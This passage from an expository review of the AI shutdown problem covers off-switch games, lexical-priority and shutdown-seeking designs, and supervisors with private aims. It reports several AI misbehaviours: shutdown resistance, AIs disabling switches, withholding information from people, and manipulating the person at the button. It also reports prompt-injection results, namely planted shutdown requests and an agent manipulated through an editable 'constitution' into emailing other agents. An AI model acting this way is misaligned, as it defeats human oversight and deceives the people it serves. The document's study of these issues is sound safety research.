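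*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* replaces the large weights with a strict order. The human tells the AI whether to shut down, and the AI then chooses whether to obey and how to carry out her task. If the AI gets a bonus of 10 for following her instruction but could gain 3 on each remaining task by ignoring it, it obeys with three tasks left but not with four. A larger finite bonus only raises the number of tasks at which it disobeys. An infinite bonus would make the AI useless, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so it couldn't tell a good way of doing the task from a bad one.

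Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the AI compare its options first by obedience, and by their value for the task only when they are equally obedient. They call this lexical priority because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. No number of tasks can then outweigh an order to shut down.

They also prove that the AI's preference about shutdown must depend on the instruction, a dependence that is difficult to learn from examples. If the training data don't record what the human ordered, the AI learns whatever she wanted more often. It then tries to stay on when she wants it off, or to shut down when she wants it on. They suggest building the priority into the AI and letting it learn only her preferences about the task.

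### An AI whose main goal is to shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) objects that designs which leave shutdown to people require them to judge well when an AI has become dangerous, and to act while it still benefits them. Conitzer suggests making shutdown the AI's main goal and the useful task its second. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had made a similar proposal.

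In Conitzer's setup, the designers put an AI that wants to be shut down behind two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. They make the outer barrier as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to worry them could get through it and reach the button. A less capable AI fails to reach the button and does the task instead.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, under four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger. That AI must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer considers these assumptions strong, and the last one makes the method depend on human judgement again. After a shutdown, a company could strengthen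 the inner barrier and try again, and competition might push it to do so.

### What a strategic human can still influence

All four designs are meant to make shutdown independent of what the AI infers from a button press. A human's motives can still affect what each AI does before the press.

Thornley's AI wouldn't give up anything to stay on, so a human can't get her way by threatening to switch it off. But if it learns its task from her, she can misreport what she wants, like the flatmate who asks for 38 degrees. Thornley's rule also doesn't settle the choice between a project that brings benefits early and one that brings them late. If a designer made that choice depend on how likely shutdown was, the human could steer the AI towards quick projects by seeming ready to press the button.

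Nayebi's AI waits for the human to decide, whatever her motives, but it can send her a message first. Among the true messages with the least impact, it chooses the one it expects to lead to the best result on the task, given her likely response. If it expects her to stop a good plan for selfish reasons, it may mention the facts that make her less likely to stop it.

Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human reports her preferences honestly, and those reports determine how their AI does its task. Their model doesn't cover attempts to influence her order to stop or continue, because she gives it before the AI chooses anything. An AI that expected the order later could satisfy its first priority equally well by obeying either order, so its second priority would lead it to prefer the one that let it achieve more. If it expected her to stop it for reasons of her own, it would have an incentive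 to change her mind first, unless some other rule prevented this.

In one version of Conitzer's design, people promise to shut the AI down if it does its work well. Whoever can keep or break that promise has power over the AI. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that wants to shut down but can't reach the button might do harm to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious. Still, such an AI has a reason to study what makes the person at the button press it.

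### A narrower problem

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from AI depends on only a much narrower version of the shutdown problem. In this version, the AI must shut down on request, and must not try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Resisting shutdown partway through a list of sums doesn't count as a failure. Thorstad also drops the requirement that the AI not cause its own shutdown, since it may be good if an AI about to cause a catastrophe encourages people to stop it.

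On this view, Thornley's first theorem describes an AI that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request can change the AI's behaviour in two ways. It gives the AI evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are. It may also make an AI that respects people's wishes dislike interfering with the button, even if it wouldn't have minded before, which would break the theorem's condition that the AI doesn't care about interference as such.

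The appeal to evidence makes shutdown depend on the value of the signal again. A human who gains by stopping the AI has a reason to sound alarmed, and an AI that knows this will discount her alarm. The appeal to respect avoids this difficulty only if the AI respects her wishes even when it thinks they are mistaken or selfish. Thorstad replies that an AI can be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. But most disputes over a switch have much lower stakes, and the narrower problem does not cover them.

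### Objections to unconditional obedience

Critics object that these designs make an AI less useful. Thorstad's main example is the agent with no preference between long and short games. If it could collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, it would still play each half the time and average 50.5 coins. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and others acknowledge that their measure of usefulness misses this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length.

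The drawback takes a different form in each design. Nayebi's AI always waits for permission, so it could be as tiresome as Freedman and Gleave's household robot. Conitzer's AI might spend its time trying to reach the button, although Conitzer expects that designers could make it worthwhile for the AI to give up after a short while. Lexical priority sacrifices little performance as long as nobody orders a shutdown, because the AI is free to do its task as well as it can.

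Strict priorities work less well for other rules. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown order is clearer and its consequences are easier to plan for.

An AI that shuts down regardless of why somebody pressed the button obeys a thief or a saboteur as readily as its owner. Defenders of this design can answer that the AI doesn't have to obey every order to act just because it obeys every order to stop, so a malicious presser can deprive people of its work but can't direct it. How much harm this does depends on what happens when the AI stops. Benavoli and colleagues compare it to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is on board. Soares and colleagues mention an AI that is constructing a building, where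 stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby. Conitzer worries that people might come to depend on an AI so heavily that shutting it down would itself be a disaster.

An AI could refuse to obey people it took for impostors, but whether it stopped would again depend on its own judgement. A lock on the button would avoid this, because the AI would still obey every press. But the lock only limits who can press the button, and the person with the key may have bad judgement or selfish aims.

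Nayebi proves that an obedient AI can still do harm. Suppose its plan is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. If the human approves everything, an AI that always waits for her decision ends up with −2. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a shutdown problem as solved only if people don't end up worse off on average. Nayebi reports their proof that three conditions together guarantee this: the AI obeys, immediate shutdown is not harmful on average, and the human stops the AI whenever what she knows suggests that shutdown would be better.

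The designs in this section aim to ensure that the AI shuts down when told to. For this to go well, the human must also pay attention and want the right thing. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, and acknowledges that this is false. The person with the button may gain by stopping a plan that would benefit everybody else, and an AI that obeys unconditionally will let her. How much harm this does depends on how far her interests differ from theirs.

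## When the person at the switch has aims of her own

According to the off-switch theorem, an AI that is trying to maximise a rational human's payoff gains by deferring to her. Here, the person who holds the switch is also the person the AI serves. With a second human, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work, these can be different people. The person at the switch can then judge a plan perfectly and still stop it for a reason that the AI's objective leaves out.

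Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two AIs, each of which can ask a human to choose its action. They note that a human player in game theory would consider the AIs' payoffs and act strategically, but they assume that she follows a fixed strategy because a real person is unlikely to understand how an AI models the world. She can stop a plan she dislikes without that understanding. She needs it only if she wants to use the switch to change what the AI proposes, and their assumption excludes that.

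### How aims come apart

A person who can switch off an AI may have a personal reason to do so, even when she knows what its work is worth to others. For example, an AI may plan a town's roadworks for the benefit of everyone who uses the roads, but the official who can switch it off may live on the street it is about to dig up. Similarly, an employee may supervise an AI whose next improvement would make the employee's job unnecessary.

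The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that such rules rarely specify who may use the button, or when. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator. That rule works because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe, but someone can still press the button without cause and injure the riders.

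A stop can also affect far more people than intended. Perez describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government was acting on a security concern, and people who used the models for unrelated work bore much of the burden.

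The AI's objective may also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in an AI's reward function "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because designers can't foresee every situation or express everything they care about. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that whenever the reward function differs from what people value, the AI and the human are in effect playing a game in which each may gain at the other's expense.

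### A private cost

In the running example, the AI's action is worth U, which is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 2. Here the human knows U and bears a private loss c if the action goes ahead. Her payoff is U − c if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, so she presses the switch whenever U is below c. The figures that follow are an original calculation, not a published result.

If the switch is binding, only actions worth more than c go ahead. This happens with probability (2 − c)/3, and those actions are worth (2 + c)/2 on average. For any c between −1 and 2, the AI's expected payoff is the product of the two:

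(4 − c²)/6

Acting without asking is worth 0.5, so the value of the switch to the AI is

(1 − c²)/6

| Private cost c | Chance of a press | AI's payoff with a binding switch | Value of a binding switch to the AI | Value of an advisory switch to the AI | Value of a binding switch to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17% | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
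| 1 | 67% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 83% | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

When her private cost c is 0.5, she blocks some good actions, but only the least valuable ones, and the AI still gets three quarters of the benefit it would get from an impartial human. At c = 1, the actions she stops are worth exactly 0 on average, so the switch is worth nothing. At c = 1.5, she stops five actions in six, and these are worth 0.25 on average, so the AI would do better without the switch.

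If c is negative, she gains privately from the action, perhaps because she owns shares in the company that carries it out. She then lets some bad actions through, but every action she stops is bad, so the AI is never worse off than without a switch. If c is below −1, she never presses the switch, so it is worth 0.

This asymmetry depends on what the AI would do on its own. If U lay between −2 and 1 instead, the AI would do nothing without her input. A human who stopped the AI too often could then do no harm, because it would not have acted anyway. But a human who gained 1.5 from the action would approve so many bad actions that deferring to her would leave the AI 0.21 worse off.

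An advisory press protects the AI from a large private cost, provided the AI knows the cost. A press means that U lies between −1 and c, with an average of (c − 1)/2. If c is below 1, the average is negative and the AI stops, as it would if the switch were binding. If c is above 1, the average is positive and the AI is right to carry on. At c = 1.5, an advisory press is therefore worth 0 and a binding one −0.21.

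An AI that wrongly believes c is 0 will heed every press, so at c = 1.5 it gets 0.29, the same as if the switch were binding. If it wrongly believes an impartial human has a private cost of 1.5, it ignores her and loses the 1/6 she could have contributed. When it knows only that c is either 0 or 1.5, it should heed a press as long as the probability that c is 1.5 is below 4/9.

Wängberg and colleagues also treat the off-switch game as non-cooperative, because the AI and the human may disagree about what is good for her. But in their model a human who doesn't share the AI's payoff has exactly the opposite one, which is a poor description of a human with a private cost. At c = 0.5, she stops every bad action and a quarter of the good ones. By their formula, the AI's payoff from deferring is then 0.5, no better than acting alone, but the correct value is 0.625. An AI that relied on the formula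 would start bypassing her at half the private cost that justifies it.

*Human Control* gives conditions under which an AI in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. One condition is that the human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better. Any private cost to her above 0 can break this condition, even one small enough that the AI still gains from her having the switch.

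### Strangers at the switch

An intruder may press the switch for reasons unrelated to the merits of the action. If an intruder always presses, a binding switch makes the AI lose the 0.5 it would have gained by acting. If the person at the switch is an intruder with probability p and otherwise an impartial human, the switch is worth 1/6 − 2p/3 to the AI, which is negative when p exceeds 1/4.

Poland's railways had this problem in August 2023. According to Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023), hackers used railway frequencies to send a signal that brought trains in the north-west of the country to an emergency stop. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* explains that any train or post could stop all the trains nearby, and that the radio system couldn't check who was calling. Within days, people abusing the signal had stopped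 dozens of trains. The lack of an identity check makes the signal useful in an emergency, because a driver who sees an obstacle on the line has no time to prove who they are, but it also makes the signal easy to abuse.

With AI agents, the false order can come through another AI. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which someone other than an agent's owner got it to save a link to a "constitution" that the person could edit. The person then added a security test day to the document. In response, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down, including by sending one of them a manipulative email.

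Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how AI models respond to orders of uncertain origin. They planted 32 shutdown requests per model in files and query results that the model read while doing a programming task. Nobody with authority had sent these requests, so the right response was to keep working. They also sent requests as plain messages, which the model should have obeyed, and repeated this with a tool for checking whether a message carried the operator's signature. The results for four of the seven models were:

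| Model | Stopped for a planted request | Failed to stop for a plain request | Failed to stop when it could check the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 32 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 32 | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5 | 1 of 32 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 32 | 47.5% | 11.7% |

Without the tool, the models that strangers could stop most easily were also among those that obeyed real orders most often. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check where a request came from "trade one failure for the other". The comparison is rough because they planted few requests and used only one wording. With the tool, all four models obeyed real orders more often.

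A signature shows who sent an order but not why. It can keep out an intruder, but an employee with a private cost of 1.5 has a valid signature and will still stop five out of six actions.

### Using the switch as a threat

So far the human has only reacted to the AI's plan. She may also be able to use the switch to change the plan. In another original example, the AI chooses plan A or plan B, and she sees the choice before deciding whether to press a binding switch. The payoffs are:

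| Outcome | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 | 2 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

She prefers plan B, so she tells the AI that she will press unless it chooses B. If the AI chooses A anyway, pressing would reduce her own payoff from 1 to 0, so she won't press. An AI that knows her payoffs therefore ignores the threat, chooses A and gets 3.

In another equilibrium, she plans to press if the AI chooses A, so the AI chooses B. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because she never has to carry out her plan when the AI chooses B. Game theorists usually reject such equilibria because she would not want to press if the AI did choose A.

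The threat works if she can commit to it. She might install a device that presses the switch automatically unless the AI chooses B. If the AI knows about the device, it can get 0 from A or 1 from B, so it chooses B. Its payoff falls from 3 to 1, and hers rises from 1 to 2.

The AI heard the truth, and once the device is in place, hearing about it raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1. But she installed the device only because she expected the AI to hear about it. If she installed it and the AI couldn't hear about it, the AI would choose A, the device would shut it down, and she would get 0 instead of 1. She gains by installing the device only if the AI has more than a one-half chance of hearing about it. The AI's ability to hear the threat is worth −2 when her response is counted.

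The AI can avoid this loss by committing first. If it is bound to choose A whatever she says, and she knows this, installing the device would only lose her the 1 she gets from plan A, so she leaves the switch alone and the AI gets 3 again. Schelling's collecting agency, which can't hear a debtor's threats, protects its client in the same way. But if she and the AI both commit before learning what the other has done, the device shuts the AI down and both get 0.

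An AI can ignore threats without ignoring the switch. Her press is still binding, so she can stop a plan that would really harm her. But the AI may be unable to tell a threat from a warning. If plan A would give her −1, she would press without any device, and she would have good reason to say so beforehand. A human who merely prefers B would make the same announcement. If the AI thinks A harms her with probability h, it expects 3(1 − h) from A and 1 from B, so it should give way if h is above 2/3. A human who wants plan B therefore gains by making plan A look harmful to her.

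An AI that expects threats may also have a reason to keep people uninformed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a strategic AI might withhold information to influence how people rewrite its reward function. In the example, she can't insist on plan B if the AI never mentions it. A designer who wanted an AI to resist threats would have to make sure it didn't resist them by hiding its options.

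The threat works only if the AI has to obey the switch. If it could ignore the switch, it could continue with plan A after she pressed and still get 3. The threat also works only if the AI's objective differs from hers, since an AI that cared only about her payoff would choose plan B without the threat.

### Listening or handing over the decision

The human makes the final decision if the switch is binding, but only advises the AI if the switch is advisory. This difference is larger when the AI chooses an amount than when it chooses between yes and no.

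In the funding example, an AI facing a manager with a small bias loses less by giving her whatever she asks for than by listening and then deciding for itself. If it could commit to handing over the decision in this way, she would be better off as well, because she would get exactly what she wanted. The AI's average losses, assuming the most informative equilibrium when it listens, are:

| Bias | Listening | Handing over the decision | Ignoring her |
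|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.083 |

The AI does best to hand her the decision when her bias is at most about 0.29, which includes every case in which she could have told it anything useful. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a decision maker does better to delegate to a better-informed person than to ask for her report, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty.

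An intermediary can reverse this result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports, which gives the junior official less reason to distort them. For some levels of bias, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating.

Dessein's argument has less force for an off switch, because the AI chooses only between going ahead and stopping. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that even a slight conflict makes the listener want to adjust the adviser's recommendation when the options form a continuous scale, but isn't enough to make the listener reject it when there are only a few separate options. The advisory and binding switches in the running example are therefore worth the same for any c between −1 and 1. When c is above 1, an AI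 that keeps the decision avoids the loss.

However, handing over the decision has another advantage when the human has to work for her information. *Optimally Biased Expertise* points out that merely listening to an adviser can fail in this case. If she expects to be ignored, she has no reason to find anything out, and the decision maker is then right to ignore her. Neither can escape this alone. A human with a binding switch has a reason to inform herself because she knows her decision will count.

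Her private cost can even make her a better supervisor. Suppose finding out U takes effort worth 0.2. An impartial human won't make the effort, because knowing U would raise her payoff by only 1/6. She will let every action through, and the AI will get 0.5. A human with a private cost of 0.5 will make the effort, because knowing U raises her payoff by 0.375, and the AI will get 0.625. If the AI's objective leaves out the human's effort, the AI therefore does better with the human who has a private cost at the switch.

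### Whose loss

All these losses are measured by the AI's objective. If that objective is wrong, a switch that lowers the AI's payoff may still protect people.

Carey gives an example in which the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, independently of θ, a programmer's sign error makes the AI believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The AI then expects at least 2 from the risky action and takes it whatever the human tells it.

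The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which reduces the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does. Letting her recommend shutdown partway through the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no reason to follow her advice.

A binding shutdown order does help. She first tells the AI to take the safe action. A sound AI obeys, for a payoff of 1. A faulty AI takes the risky action anyway, and she shuts it down before it does any harm, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is now 0.9. Her first order also tests the AI, because only a faulty one disobeys it.

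The faulty AI estimates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it calculates that shutdown loses 28 on average. Measured by people's actual payoff, shutdown avoids an average loss of 24. A faulty AI would avoid the point at which she can shut it down if it could, and Carey shows that the danger then returns. He argues for a small, separately checked piece of software that enforces shutdown even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

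*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that an AI in an assistance game treats shutdown as evidence. It is a feature if the AI's model is sound and the action causes the human a private loss of 1.5, because the AI can then discount her presses of the switch. It is a bug if the AI's model omits a real harm of 1.5 that the action does to people. She presses in exactly the same cases either way, so the AI can't tell from her presses which situation it is in.

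A designer can still compare the stakes. If the harm is real, a binding switch raises people's payoff by 1.04 on average. If she is only protecting herself, and her own loss doesn't count, the switch lowers it by 0.21. A binding switch is therefore worth having if the chance that the AI has overlooked a real harm is above one in six. An AI that is certain of its objective puts that chance at 0, however high its designers think it is.

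The threat can also be read in two ways. If plan A gives 3 to people who will never come near the switch, the human who forces the AI to choose B takes from them for her own benefit. If the AI's estimate of 3 is wrong and only her payoff is real, B is the better plan and her threat corrects the AI's mistake.

For people who supervise an AI that knows more than they do, the off switch is a veto. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually gives a person a lower expected payoff than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An AI that would take the risky action in Carey's example is such an extreme case. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* argues that a veto can also be the better choice when the conflict is smaller, if it discourages the better-informed party from proposing poor projects that it would carry out under full delegation.

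For example, suppose an AI gains 1 from each project it completes and loses 1 each time somebody stops one. Four projects in five benefit people by 2 and the fifth harms them by 10, and the AI knows which is which. With no veto, people lose 0.4 per project on average. If they can recognise a bad project 60% of the time and never stop a good one, the AI expects to lose by proposing a bad one, so it proposes only the good ones. People then get 1.6 on average, compared with 0.8 if the AI still proposed everything. The veto raises their average payoff by 2, and 0.8 of that comes from the AI withholding bad projects that people would have failed to stop.

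Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might learn how well aligned an AI is from its willingness to seek their input, because human intervention is worse for a badly aligned AI than for a well-aligned one, by each AI's own objective. In the running example, an AI that shares the human's payoff expects to gain 1/6 from her binding switch. One that overestimates the value of every action by 1.5 expects to lose 0.21, so it would accept a small loss to disable the switch. Counting how often an AI asks would not be enough, because a strategic AI could ask about decisions on which it already agrees with people and act alone on the rest.

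## What can go wrong when the human is honest

Suppose now that the human shares the AI's payoff, decides rationally and never tries to mislead it. The off-switch theorem implies that the AI should then defer, but the theorem also assumes that she knows everything relevant that the AI knows. People who supervise AI systems often know less. For example, an AI may have read every line of the code it is about to run, while the person approving the run has read only a summary.

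### When each side sees something different

Garber and colleagues model this as a partially observable off-switch game. The moves and shared payoff are the same as before, but each player sees only part of the situation, and in the basic version they can't communicate.

In the main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code for the job and checked it. Only the AI knows whether this is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth:

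| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails to delete anything on the newer one.

If the AI always waits for her decision, she must decide based only on her version number. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

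The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The human stops modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and approves it on version 2.0, which yields 5. The average payoff is 7/4, higher than for any other pair of strategies. The AI bypasses a rational human half the time, and she benefits from it. If the AI also waited with legacy code, she would stop it on version 1.0, where it works, because she couldn't rule out that it was modern.

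The problem arises only when each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. An AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Full communication also removes the problem. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait, and the payoff would rise to 2.

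### Waiting as a message

If the AI waits only when the code is modern, the human can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. This makes no difference in the file-deletion game, because she makes the same decisions as before. It does make a difference in another of Garber and colleagues' examples, which works like a game with two coins.

The human sees one coin and the AI sees the other. The AI's action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. If the AI always waits for her approval, the action is worth 0.5 on average whatever her coin shows, so she always approves. Now suppose the AI acts at once when its coin shows heads and waits when it shows tails. When it waits, she knows its coin shows tails, so she approves if hers shows heads and stops the action otherwise. The average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

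The AI could equally well act on tails and wait on heads, so she and the AI have to agree on what waiting means. If the AI acts on heads and waits on tails but she assumes the reverse, she approves exactly when the coins match. The payoff then falls to 0, which is lower than if the AI had always waited.

### Better information, less waiting

One might expect an AI to wait more often for a human who knows more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In a variant of the file-deletion game, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

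| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she stops it. If it is 2, she approves. The AI does best to wait every time, and the payoff is 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She can then stop the code on version 1.0 and approve it on 1.1, which she couldn't do before. The AI does best by running type A code without asking and waiting when the code is type B. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the payoff rises to 4/3. If the AI still waited every time, the payoff would be only 7/6, because she would also stop type A code on version 1.0, where it is worth 1.

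Making the AI less informed can also make it consult its user less. In another example, an AI that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs does best to consult its user when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to consult her only when there are few, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Payoff and deference can therefore move in different directions. Better information can't lower the best joint payoff, but better information or a larger vocabulary of messages can make the AI wait more or less often.

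Garber and colleagues argue that whether the AI waits can matter even when the payoff is as high as possible, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what the human wants. An AI that waits less gives her fewer chances to notice the omission. A designer who gives people better information, hoping the AI will consult them more, may get a higher payoff but fewer consultations.

### A human who ignores the AI's cue

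In the coin game, the human works out what it means when the AI waits. Garber and colleagues prove with an example that better information can lower the shared payoff if she ignores this cue.

Their example is abstract, but it could describe computers of three ages and code of two types, again with all six combinations equally likely:

| Her computer | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1 |
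| Middle-aged | 2 | −3 |
| Old | −4 | −4 |

At first she can tell only whether the computer is old. If it isn't, running the code is worth 1/4 on average, so she approves. The AI can predict this, so it waits when the code is type A and switches itself off when the code is type B. If she approved type B code, it would gain 1 on a new computer but lose 3 on a middle-aged one. The payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

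Now suppose she learns exactly which computer she has. If it is middle-aged, the code is worth −1/2 on average given what she knows, so she stops it, even when the code is type A and worth 2. If the AI kept its old strategy, the payoff would fall from 1/2 to 1/6. The AI's best response is to wait every time, so the code runs only on new computers and the payoff is 1/3. Her extra information is therefore worth −1/3 if the AI's behaviour stays fixed and −1/6 if the AI adjusts.

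The human is honest, her information is correct, and she and the AI want the same thing. When she knew less, she let the AI screen out the bad code. Once she knows more, she overrules the AI on middle-aged computers without considering why it asked. If she understood that the AI waits only when the code is type A, she would approve the code on those computers, and the payoff would stay at 1/2.

This human's decisions don't depend on the AI's strategy, so Good's theorem applies, and better information for the AI can't do this kind of harm.

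### Reasons to keep the human in the dark

In the last example, an AI that could choose how much she learned about her computer would tell her less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI that shares a person's payoff has an incentive to do this. Under the paper's definition, an action interferes with the person's observations if it leaves her less informed than another available action with the same effect on everything else.

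An AI with no private information never needs to interfere. Suppose it tries to install a program on a remote machine that keeps no logs, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gives a payoff of 0. The best AI therefore turns logging on first, revealing its own failures, because she then runs the experiment only after a success and the expected payoff rises to 0.5.

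An AI that knows something the human doesn't may do better to hide some information from her. Suppose she looks at a list of the available versions of a program and installs one. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, she picks it a quarter of the time from the full list, but every time if the AI removes the other three.

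She learns less from the shorter list if she doesn't know how the AI edits it. But if she knows that the AI removes incompatible versions, the shorter list shows her which ones are compatible, which the full list wouldn't have done. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint policy in which the AI doesn't interfere, if we judge the AI's policy as a whole and assume that she knows it. This is because the AI can always switch to a more informative policy, and she can ignore whatever she doesn't need.

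The AI also doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell her which version to install. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An AI may also interfere to find out what a person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a great deal about whether a machine has graphics processors and only a little about who made its main processor. Neither machine has graphics processors, so her choice will reveal only the weaker preference. If the AI makes one machine appear to have them, her choice reveals the stronger preference, and the AI can use that information when it picks machines for her later. This incentive disappears if she and the AI can communicate freely. It would also disappear if they had agreed on a code, such as choosing the first machine to mean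 "I like graphics processors", but she would sometimes have to choose a machine she liked less.

Human error provides another incentive. Suppose a command has two options. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The human can learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, or only which is better from a short summary. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she chooses correctly about 73% of the time when she knows that 1 is at stake, and almost always when she knows that 7 is. Her expected payoff with the manual is therefore about 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 in either case and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 3.93. The manual does harm because she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake.

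Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The simulated human saw the first number for every product. The AI saw the second number for some of them and could hide products from her. When the AI saw none of the second numbers, hiding products only did harm. As it saw more of them, hiding more products became worthwhile. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounted to choosing for her.

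These results make it harder to judge an AI that withholds information, because it may have good or bad reasons. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them.

### An AI that would rather not know

So far we have assumed that the AI maximises its expected payoff and is certain that it will use new information correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real AI systems may meet neither condition, and may then have no incentive to learn what people want. People often give extra weight to the worst that could happen, and may want their AI systems to do the same. But the philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that an agent with this attitude sometimes prefers to avoid free information, because the information might mislead it.

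Neth gives no figures, but it is easy to construct an example. Suppose the AI values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much:

value = x₁ + Σ Pr(at least xᵢ)² (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, and the others follow in increasing order. If the probability were not squared, this would be the ordinary expected payoff.

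A plan is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the human's report on it is right 80% of the time. Without a report, the AI values the plan at −1 + 0.5² × 2 = −0.5, so it does nothing and gets 0. If the human reports that the plan is good, the AI values it at −1 + 0.8² × 2 = 0.28 and acts. Before the AI hears the report, listening gives it a 10% chance of −1, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 1, which it values at −1 + 0.9² + 0.4² = −0.03. This is less than the 0 it gets without a report, so it would rather not listen, even though listening would raise its average payoff from 0 to 0.3.

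Defenders of the off-switch game can rightly reply that if the human judges perfectly, deferring to her gives at least as good a result as acting or switching off, whatever the plan is worth. An AI following any rule that favors an option that is never worse and sometimes better will therefore defer. The aversion appears only if her decision might be wrong.

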